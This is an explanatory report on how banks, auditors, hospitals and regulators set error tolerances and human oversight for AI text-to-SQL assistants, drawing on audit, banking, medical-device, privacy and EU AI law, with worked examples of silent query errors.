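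A 5 percent limit is less lax than it sounds for a bank's books, because a missing approval seldom means a wrong figure, and the loan may well be recorded at the correct amount. AS 2315 notes that deviations at a given rate would ordinarily lead to misstatements at a lower rate. The auditor also tests the balances themselves, so she does not depend on the approvals alone.

AI-written queries don't have this margin. When an auditor samples the assistant's answers for errors, each deviation is already a wrong figure. A finding that fewer than 5 percent of answers are wrong could still mean nearly 50 wrong figures in every thousand.

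### How a 99.9 percent system can misstate the accounts

Suppose the bank's finance department asks the assistant 1,000 questions while preparing its annual accounts, and 999 of the answers are correct. The wrong one is the total of loans more than 90 days overdue. A faulty filter leaves out one group of loans, so the bank sets aside 6 million dollars too little for losses and reports a profit of 86 million instead of 80 million. The overstatement is 7.5 percent, well above the rule of thumb.

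An auditor who draws 59 of the 1,000 answers at random has a 94 percent chance of missing the wrong one. She would then conclude, correctly, that the error rate is below 5 percent. The assistant also meets its supplier's claim of 99.9 percent. Neither result reflects the 6 million dollars, because both count answers, while materiality depends on amounts and their consequences. A longer test would not solve this, because even proof that fewer than one answer in a thousand was wrong would not show whether a wrong answer involved 6 dollars or 6 million.

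Auditors have two established ways of dealing with unequal amounts. AS 2315 lets them examine all of certain items instead of sampling them, such as those in which a single error could exceed the tolerable misstatement. For the rest, they can use monetary unit sampling, which treats each dollar as a separate item, so a balance of $10 million is ten times as likely to be selected as a balance of $1 million.

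A bank could treat AI-written queries the same way, with a person checking every figure that could change profit by 3 million dollars or more and a sample of the others. It should choose figures by how wrong they could be, not just by how large they look. A method that favours large reported amounts is weak at finding figures that are too small, such as the total of overdue loans, which was too low because loans were missing from it.

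### Reports and queries as audit evidence

Auditors call figures from a client's database "information produced by the entity". The term covers standard reports, spreadsheets and query results, so it already applies to the results of AI-written queries. *AS 1105: Audit Evidence*, another PCAOB standard, requires auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of this information or the company's controls over them. Auditors must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

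An auditor who receives the list of overdue loans might start by checking the query's date, its filters and which branches it covers. She compares the total of the underlying loans with the general ledger, the company's main accounting record. She then picks loans from the list and looks up their payment records, which tests accuracy. To test completeness, she picks overdue loans from the payment records and looks for them on the list. This last step could find the loans that the faulty filter dropped.

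With conventional software, a fixed report runs the same code every month, so auditors can often avoid repeating tests. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on internal control, an auditor can test an automated control thoroughly once and in later years mainly confirm that nobody has changed the program. This is safe only if the company has good control over program changes.

A text-to-SQL assistant breaks that assumption because it writes a new query for each question, and the same question may produce different SQL next quarter. An auditor who has tested the March query has learned little about the June one. The bank can avoid this problem by saving the March query once an expert has approved it and running that exact text in June. The assistant has then helped draft a report, which the auditor can test like any other. This is a good reason to allow only verified queries for recurring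 figures in the accounts, even if the assistant answers most new questions correctly.

### The accuracy of risk data

Banks also produce figures that never appear in their accounts, such as their total exposure to one borrower across all subsidiaries. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, many large banks could not add up these exposures quickly or correctly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239. It applies to the world's largest banks, and national supervisors can extend it to others.

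The committee expects risk data to be accurate and reliable both in normal times and in a crisis. It wants controls over risk data as robust as those over accounting data, and expects banks to reconcile the two sets of data where appropriate. It also calls for largely automated aggregation, to reduce the chance of error. A text-to-SQL assistant is automated, but it can bring back the variability that the committee wanted to remove from manual work.

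BCBS 239 sets no maximum error rate and makes senior management responsible for setting accuracy requirements, which should reflect how critical the decisions based on the data are. The Basel Committee compares these requirements to accounting materiality, under which an omission or misstatement may be material if it could influence the risk decisions of those who use the report. A bank must be able to explain why it chose its requirements. By this standard, a supplier's promise of 99.9 percent accuracy is a poor explanation because it isn't based on the decisions the bank will make with the data.

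The principles also call for a dictionary of concepts, so that the whole bank defines its data consistently. A semantic layer can serve as a dictionary that software can apply. Without one, two departments may ask the assistant for "exposure to Harbour Mills" and get different figures because only one includes undrawn credit lines.

In a 2023 progress report, the Basel Committee found that only 2 of 31 large banks fully complied with all the principles. An AI assistant therefore often queries data that already has problems, and even a correct query returns a wrong total when the data is incomplete.

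Regulators can fine a bank for weak data controls and slow repairs without showing that some percentage of its figures is wrong. In 2020 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, ordered Citigroup to repair its risk management and controls, and the OCC fined Citigroup's subsidiary Citibank 400 million dollars. In July 2024 the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup about 60.6 million dollars for continuing weaknesses in its management of data quality, and the OCC fined Citibank another 75 million dollars for insufficient progress.

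### US guidance on models leaves out generative AI

US banks managed the risks of their statistical models under 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued a replacement. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. They also withdrew a separate 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

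The new guidance bases oversight on how a model is used, much as SAB 99 bases error tolerance on what matters to readers of the accounts. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much its output affects business decisions (its exposure). The Federal Reserve says some purposes generally carry greater risk, such as meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk. It adds that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misuse it. Banks set their own performance thresholds.

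A text-to-SQL assistant probably falls outside the guidance's definition of a model, which covers only systems that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that rests on no such theory. The assistant's language model is statistical, but it produces a query, and the database then calculates the figure by ordinary arithmetic. A sum of loan balances, for example, is not an estimate. The wording leaves some room for the opposite reading, which treats the assistant and the database as a single system that turns a question into a number through a statistical process. Banks that classify the assistant as a model on this basis would be making a cautious choice.

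The argument has little practical effect for current assistants, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. Generative AI produces new text or other content, including SQL, and agentic AI carries out several steps on its own, such as searching for tables and running queries. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect banks to determine suitable controls for excluded tools through their general risk management.

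The assistant's queries can also matter under the guidance when they supply data to a model it covers. Suppose a bank uses a conventional statistical model to predict loan losses, and an analyst prepares the model's input with an AI-written query. The guidance covers the loss model. It treats input quality as one source of model risk and includes a critical assessment of inputs among the tests a bank may run. If the query counts a loan twice, the error enters a model that the bank is supposed to validate.

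The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for not following it, although they may act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The *American Banker* column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

In April the agencies also promised to ask "in the near future" for public comments on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By late November 2026 there was no sign that they had done so. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

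### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the US government's new term for AI in general, not just for systems cleverer than people. The framework issued with the bulletin, OCC (2026), sets out what bank examiners may consider when a bank uses AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it fits text-to-SQL assistants better than the April guidance does.

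The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, while technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. More consequential uses may justify more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

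The OCC's framework sorts AI uses into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest, Tier 4, as use under human control that exposes no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers uses in which the AI has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. An assistant that reads loan records would not fit this description of Tier 4, even if it can only run SELECT statements. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples place AI-assisted loan underwriting in Tier 2 and real-time credit decisions in Tier 1. The same assistant could therefore move up a tier once underwriters base decisions on its answers.

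Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that a use approved for internal research may need additional review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". A bank may also write down testable limits for a system. For a text-to-SQL assistant, it could state that staff may use unreviewed answers to explore loan data but may not copy them into a regulatory return. Under the OCC framework as Mayer Brown reports it, the bank could treat such copying as a control failure even if the figure looked reasonable.

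According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This applies directly to a system with high average accuracy. The 6 million dollar error above is one such rare event. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose suppliers update them.

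The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the framework lists transaction monitoring and sanctions screening among the anti-money-laundering areas where AI may raise compliance questions. It adds that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. If an AI-written query omits a suspicious account, the bank is still responsible for reporting it.

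The framework creates no new requirements and prescribes no scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but they will probably pay attention to it because it indicates what examiners may ask. Reuters reported in October that US regulators were already asking banks whether people remain involved in key decisions and whether the banks can trace what AI agents have done (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Reuters cited unnamed sources, and the questions concerned autonomous agents more than database queries.

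### Securities firms and the missing threshold

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers, reminded firms in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 still requires firms to supervise their business properly, whether they build an AI tool or buy it. If a firm uses generative AI in its supervision, its procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy and the integrity of the data.

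In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs and check regularly for errors. With these records, a broker using a text-to-SQL assistant could find every figure that came from a version later found to be faulty. FINRA lets each firm decide how many outputs to review.

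None of these standards and guidance documents sets a numerical accuracy threshold for AI-written queries. The 5 percent in SAB 99 is the size of a misstatement, and the SEC staff allow it only as a starting point. The 5 percent in the auditor's sample is the rate at which people depart from a procedure, and the auditor can choose a different rate. A supplier that calls its assistant "99.9 percent accurate" has therefore not met any official standard for these queries. The bank has to set and defend a limit for each use, and for some figures it will have to check every one.

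## How error tolerance is set in healthcare

Hospitals and drug companies also set error tolerance according to how a query's result will be used, but a wrong result often harms a patient who never sees it. The kind of error matters as much as the error rate, because wrongly leaving out records usually harms different people than wrongly including them.

### Missing records and wrongly included ones

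| Use of the result | A missing record harms | A wrongly included record harms |
|---|---|---|
| Care of one patient | The patient, for instance if a drug allergy is missing | The patient, who may be denied a suitable drug |
| Recall list | The patient whom nobody calls in | The patient called in needlessly, and whoever needed the appointment |
| Hospital quality measure | Patients and insurers, if the hospital looks better than it is | The hospital, if it looks worse than it is |
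| Billing claim | The hospital, which goes unpaid | The insurer or patient who pays for care nobody gave |
| Research or trial dataset | Future patients, if side effects are missing | Future patients, if ineligible participants distort the result |

A doctor treating a patient might ask whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. If the query misses an allergy recorded in an older system, it returns no rows, and the doctor may prescribe a dangerous drug. A faulty join could add another patient's allergy to this patient's record and lead the doctor to avoid the best treatment. The doctor can limit both risks by asking the patient.

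A clinic should usually prefer a recall list that is too long to one that is too short. An unnecessary letter causes a patient some worry and a wasted morning, but a patient left off the list may go untreated for months.

The direction of harm is less obvious in a quality measure. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 diabetic patients, of whom 150 have a latest HbA1c above 9 percent and 100 have had no test. The official US measure described earlier counts both groups, so the hospital's rate is 25 percent. A query that leaves the untested patients out of the numerator returns 15 percent. Because a low rate is good, this error makes the hospital look better than it should.

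US law makes a wrongly included item on a bill more serious than a missing one. A hospital generally has to return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it. An honest query error isn't fraud, but a hospital that keeps billing after it learns of the error risks triple damages under the False Claims Act.

In a drug trial, a few missing records can change the conclusion. In a hypothetical trial of 5,000 participants, half take the new drug and half take a placebo. Ten people on the drug suffer serious liver injury, compared with four on placebo. A query misses five of the ten because a hospital recorded them under a different code, so the comparison becomes five against four and the warning disappears. The query still classified 4,995 of the 5,000 participants correctly, or 99.9 percent.

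### The COVID-19 cases England lost in 2020

In autumn 2020, Public Health England (PHE), the agency that then collected England's COVID-19 test results, temporarily lost 15,841 positive cases because of an ordinary data-handling fault that didn't involve AI. Commercial laboratories sent results as text files, and an automated process copied them into Excel templates in an old file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. The BBC reported that each case took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases. The process left out the rest without alerting anyone.

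PHE lost 957 cases on 25 September and 4,786 on 2 October, the day it discovered the fault. People who tested positive received their results as usual, but contact tracers did not receive their details, so nobody traced the people they might have infected. By the morning of 5 October, tracers had reached only about half of the missing cases.

The fault hit some areas of England much harder than others, and the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later used those differences to estimate its effects. They linked the delay to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. These estimates assume that the worst-hit areas would otherwise have fared like comparable ones, so they are much less certain than the count of lost cases.

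A reviewer who checked the cases in the templates one by one would have found nothing wrong. To notice the loss, someone had to compare the number of positive results the laboratories sent with the number PHE loaded. A text-to-SQL assistant working on PHE's data that week could have written a correct query and still returned a count thousands too low.

### Scoring risk by severity and likelihood

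Medical device makers have an established method for handling rare but serious errors. The international standard for managing device risks, ISO 14971 (last revised in 2019), defines risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The manufacturer lists possible hazards, works out how each could harm someone, estimates the severity and likelihood, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings to users only as a last resort.

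An annex to the standard divides the likelihood of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then hurts someone. For a recall list, the first is the chance that the list omits a patient, and the second is the chance that she is harmed because nobody called her in. A supplier's accuracy figure covers only the first. The second depends on what happens after the omission, such as whether her annual check-up would reveal the problem anyway.

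The National Health Service (NHS) in England applies a similar method to health software through two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. The current versions are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documentation. A hospital that builds its own text-to-SQL assistant would normally have to meet both standards.

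Organisations record the risks in a hazard log and usually score them with a matrix. The safety case for NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which defines the contents of a shared care record, uses this one:

| Likelihood of harm | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
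| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk score of 1 needs no action. A score of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A score of 3 is undesirable and is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. The number of people affected also matters. For example, one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic".

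Suppose an assistant is asked for patients whose latest HbA1c is above 9 but uses each patient's earliest result. With the data in the earlier example, it would list P1, whose blood sugar is now under control, and omit P2, who needs attention. A clinical safety officer might score the possible consequences as follows:

| What happens | Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
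| P1 receives an unnecessary letter | Inconvenience | Minor | High | 2 |
| A doctor increases P1's medication because of the old result | Dangerously low blood sugar, with recovery expected | Considerable | Very low | 2 |
| Nobody calls P2 in | Permanent loss of sight | Major | Low | 3 |
| The same error omits 40 patients | Permanent loss of sight in several people | Catastrophic | Low | 4 |

The likelihoods are illustrative, and the officer would have to justify them. The matrix defines each likelihood category in words ("low" means that harm could occur but usually won't), so an accuracy figure does not translate directly into a category.

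Better accuracy can lower the likelihood of a harm, but not its severity. Moving the last row from "low" to "very low" would reduce its score from 4 to 3, which is still undesirable and is the lowest score a catastrophic harm can get in this matrix. To reduce the score further, the clinic has to make the consequences of an omission less serious. For example, it could run a separate monthly query for diabetic patients whom no one has seen recently, so that a patient missing from one list is overlooked for weeks instead of years.

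A safety assessment of the underlying records doesn't cover the queries that staff later run on them. Rooks and Jackson (2022), in *Diabetes Record Information Standard and Self-Management Information Standard Clinical Safety Case Report*, assessed two NHS standards for sharing diabetes data, including HbA1c results. They logged 14 hazards, two of which remained undesirable. They passed all the risks on to the organisations implementing the standards, which need their own safety cases. Their report covers direct care, but they add that anyone using the data for other purposes should also consider patient safety. This would apply to a management list that a clinic later uses to send recall letters.

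Care organisations currently have to "have regard to" the NHS standards. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a stricter duty to comply, including for IT suppliers, but NHS England expects these powers to apply to future versions. It acknowledges that the current standards don't adequately address the risks of AI, a gap that all 11 of its focus groups raised. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

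### When US law treats software as a medical device

In the US, software that helps clinicians make decisions can count as a medical device. Its maker may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment or sensors.
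2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, explains how the agency interprets these conditions but is not legally binding. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version published three weeks earlier.

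Many uses of a text-to-SQL assistant don't depend on these conditions. The same law separately excludes software for hospital administration, including billing, business analytics and managing patient populations. The FDA also does not treat software as decision support if it only displays or prints patient information.

The four conditions matter once the assistant starts making recommendations for individual patients. One of the FDA's examples of excluded software reminds clinicians to order HbA1c tests, based on a patient's diagnosis and the date of the last test. This software still has to meet the fourth condition.

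A seemingly small change in the data or the task can make the software a device. A single laboratory result is medical information, but the FDA regards readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them does not meet the first condition. Software that searches records for signs of sepsis and alerts a clinician is also a device, partly because the clinician has too little time to review its reasoning.

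### Would showing the SQL be enough?

A supplier might try to meet the fourth condition by showing clinicians the SQL behind each answer. The SQL is exactly what the database ran, whereas a plain-language explanation may describe the query the assistant was supposed to write. For example, if an HbA1c query lacks its date condition, the assistant can still label the result "patients whose latest HbA1c is above 9".

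SQL alone would probably not be enough, however. The FDA recommends a plain-language explanation that the intended user can understand, and few doctors or nurses read SQL. It also recommends that the software point out missing data and show how it applied its criteria to the particular patient. The text of a query doesn't include this information, so a nurse couldn't tell from it that one patient has never had an HbA1c test, or which of P1's results put P1 on the list.

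The FDA accepts other approaches if they let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and says developers may need to test this with users. A supplier could therefore argue that showing the SQL is enough if all the users were doctors who write queries themselves.

For most clinicians, a better display would show the cut-off, each patient's recent HbA1c results with dates, and a separate list of patients without a result. It should include results the query didn't use. A nurse who saw only the 10.2 that put P1 on the list would see nothing to contradict it, but the later 7.1 would reveal the error. The SQL could be available on request, since the FDA recommends showing the most important information first and offering further detail where appropriate.

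This kind of display also reduces what the FDA calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FDA distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. A nurse who calls in P1 makes the first mistake, and a nurse who overlooks P2 makes the second. Showing more evidence about the patients on the list helps only with the first mistake. To avoid the second, the nurse needs information about the patients left off the list, such as how many diabetic patients the query examined and how many it excluded for each reason.

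The FDA can class software as a device, even if it is accurate, when clinicians cannot see the basis for its recommendations. In another of the agency's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and provide a summary of its performance, and the clinician has time to consider its suggestions. The FDA still considers it a device because the clinician cannot tell what information it took from the patient's record or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

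### Correct answers that use too much data

Showing reviewers more patient data makes errors easier to spot, but US privacy law limits how much an organisation may use. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most hospitals and doctors, to health insurers, and to suppliers that handle patient data for them. They must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the minimum information necessary for the purpose.

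A query can give the correct answer and still break this rule. Suppose a manager asks how many patients have a latest HbA1c above 9, and the correct answer is 214. The assistant can have the database count the patients and return only the total. It can also retrieve the names, addresses and full diagnoses of every diabetic patient and pass them to the language model to count. Both methods return 214, but the second uses far more patient data than a count requires.

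A query can also return too much data about the right patients. For a recall list, staff may need only names, contact details and the date of the last test. A query that begins with `SELECT *`, which returns every column, might add each patient's psychiatric history. A reviewer who checks only whether the right patients are listed would approve this query, and it would also pass a benchmark whose marking rules allow extra columns.

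The minimum-necessary rule applies to billing, quality measurement and general administration, but not when a provider requests or receives information to treat a patient. Hospitals must still define which staff need access to what, but they may let clinicians see the full records of the patients they treat. The same assistant may therefore need different limits for a ward doctor and a billing analyst, even if they ask the same question.

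Human review is itself a use of patient data, but a reviewer can often check the SQL, the row counts and a few records with names removed, without opening the full result. Logs need similar care, because a log that stores every answer soon becomes a second database of patient records.

### Records for drugs, devices and trials

A drug company has to show the FDA that its electronic records are trustworthy. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts them as equivalent to paper records. It generally covers electronic records that other FDA rules require and those a company submits to the agency. It calls for restricted access, evidence that the system works reliably, and an audit trail of who created, changed or deleted an entry and when.

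A SELECT query leaves the trial records unchanged, but its result can become a new record, such as a table of side effects in an application for drug approval. To defend that table, the company would need the exact query, the data as it stood when the query ran, and the name of the person who approved the result.

Whether Part 11 covers the assistant's query log probably depends on what the company needs the log for. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives two examples from device manufacturing. Part 11 generally applies to electronic documents a manufacturer needs as evidence that its software correctly checks materials, but it does not apply to routine activity logs the manufacturer doesn't need for this purpose. By analogy, Part 11 would probably apply to a query log that a company relies on to justify a required record.

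The FDA issued this guidance on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from September 2025. It covers software, including AI tools, that device makers use in production and quality management. Trial data falls under separate FDA guidance from October 2024, which also recommends that companies match their validation to the risk. The 2026 guidance is still useful for anyone considering a text-to-SQL assistant, because it explains how human review affects risk and includes an example about database queries.

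Under the guidance, software poses a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that endangers safety. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even if unlikely. A manufacturer therefore can't ignore silent errors just because its assistant is 99.9 percent accurate.

A human check can lower the risk rating. In an FDA example, a manufacturer uses software to order materials and deliver them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a wrong delivery should not endanger patients, and the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high. This reasoning applies to AI-written queries only if the reviewer can detect the error. A worker may be able to see that a component is wrong, but a wrong total from a query can look just like a correct one.

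In the database example, a manufacturer buys software that can query and join data from several sources and produce reports. It decides that these functions do not pose a high risk because the reports are only for monitoring and will not inform decisions about quality. It therefore relies on the supplier's validation and its own assessment of the supplier and the system, and does not test the reporting functions further. It rates the connections to the data sources as riskier because it could miss a safety trend if they fail, so it tests them in detail with written test cases.

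The same manufacturer might use a text-to-SQL assistant to count complaints about an insulin pump. If the count appears only on a general dashboard, the FDA's reasoning supports a lower rating. If managers use it to decide whether to withdraw the pump, the rating should be high, because a query that misses a group of complaints could endanger patients. The supplier's validation is less informative than in the FDA's example, because the assistant writes a new query for each question.

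### Limits that organisations set themselves

None of these rules sets a numerical accuracy threshold for AI-written queries. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set their own limits for acceptable risk, and the scores in the NHS matrix depend on the judgement of the people who assess the hazards. An assistant could meet a 99.9 percent accuracy target and still fail both the FDA's fourth condition, which concerns whether a clinician can review a recommendation, and the minimum-necessary rule, which concerns how much patient data an organisation uses.

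Clinical trials come closest to having numerical limits on error. Under ICH E6(R3), the current international guideline for conducting trials, the company or institution responsible for a trial should set acceptable ranges in advance for the factors that matter most to participants' safety and the reliability of the results, but the guideline does not supply the numbers. For example, a company could decide to accept a small share of wrong entries for participants' height but no missing deaths. A reviewer would then need to do little checking when an AI assistant compiles heights, but would have to compare every list of deaths with the original reports.

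## Deciding which queries a person must check

Banks and hospitals that set their own limits must still decide which individual queries a person should check. European Union (EU) law requires human involvement in some decisions about people, however accurate the assistant is. For most other queries, an organisation can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

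The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which it classifies mainly by purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard, or reverse the system's output.

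Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a bank or hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Banks can meet the general duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

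The two articles don't exempt accurate systems, but they also don't require a person to check every answer. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 requires each result to be checked separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. For those systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A trained credit officer who can reject an assistant's answers might therefore satisfy both articles while examining only some of its queries.

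The law does less to ensure that the overseer will notice an error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can warn a credit officer about over-reliance, but only the bank deploying the system can give her enough time to open the loan file.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

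### Which uses count as high-risk

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. They are not binding, and Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* reports that the final version should appear before the duties start. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for Annex III, including these:

| Field | High-risk | Outside the category |
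|---|---|---|
| Credit | Scoring a person's ability to repay a consumer loan or mortgage | Monitoring existing loans for the bank's own risk management; valuing collateral |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Managing health insurance claims |
| Medicine | Prioritising emergency patients; judging eligibility for public healthcare | Finding people who need preventive care, if the result does not affect who gets access |

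Medical software can also be high-risk through Annex I, if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

The Harbour Mills query is outside the credit category because the category covers only individuals and the borrower is a company, and because the bank is monitoring a loan it has already made. The HbA1c recall list also appears to be outside if the clinic uses it only to find patients who need care. If a public clinic used the list to decide who gets its few remaining appointments, the exclusion would no longer apply.

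One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that closely resembles a text-to-SQL assistant. It tells a case handler facts about an applicant for healthcare benefits, such as their age. The Commission exempts this as a narrow procedural task because the chatbot does not evaluate the facts and the handler must review them before deciding. By analogy, an assistant that looks up an applicant's existing debts for a loan officer might be exempt, but one that picks out the applicants least likely to repay would not be, because it evaluates them.

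Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself change whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The benefits chatbot qualifies for the exemption because it only supplies facts, and the handler's review ensures that the decision does not rest on those facts alone.

The law firm William Fry reads the guidelines as classifying a whole system as high-risk if its broad purpose includes even one high-risk use, which could include an assistant that answers any question from anyone in the bank. A bank that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's much heavier duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). To avoid this, a bank could exclude consumer lending decisions from the assistant's permitted uses and block its access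 to loan applications, or use a separate, closely supervised assistant for those decisions.

### Decisions that software may not make alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

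An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

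In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the final step, as many had assumed they could. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

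The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". On that basis, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its reasoning, because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

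The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. Its ruling does not make every credit score unlawful. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding that banks followed it closely. The same score would be less likely to count as a decision at a bank that weighed it alongside other factors.

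### A list of accounts to freeze

Suppose an investigator at a European bank asks the bank's AI assistant for personal accounts that received more than 10,000 euros in cash this week. The bank freezes the accounts after an employee approves the list, and employees nearly always approve every name.

Like the Harbour Mills query, this one has a faulty join. It counts each deposit in a joint account once per holder, so a couple who deposited 6,000 euros appears on the list with 12,000. An employee who looks only at the list sees a figure above the limit and would have to open the account to see the actual deposits.

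The freeze clearly affects the couple significantly, since they may be unable to pay their rent. The list probably also counts as a decision, because the CJEU defines the term broadly enough to include a calculated score. It is less clear whether the decision is solely automated. The investigator chose the criterion, but people choose the criteria of every automated system, and nobody assessed this couple's account. The employee's approval could count as human involvement only if she really considered whether to freeze the account. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

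The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies, and the court was partly concerned that this separation could leave a gap in legal protection. Here one bank runs the query and freezes the accounts, so it cannot claim that someone else made the decision. Its defence depends entirely on the quality of the employee's review.

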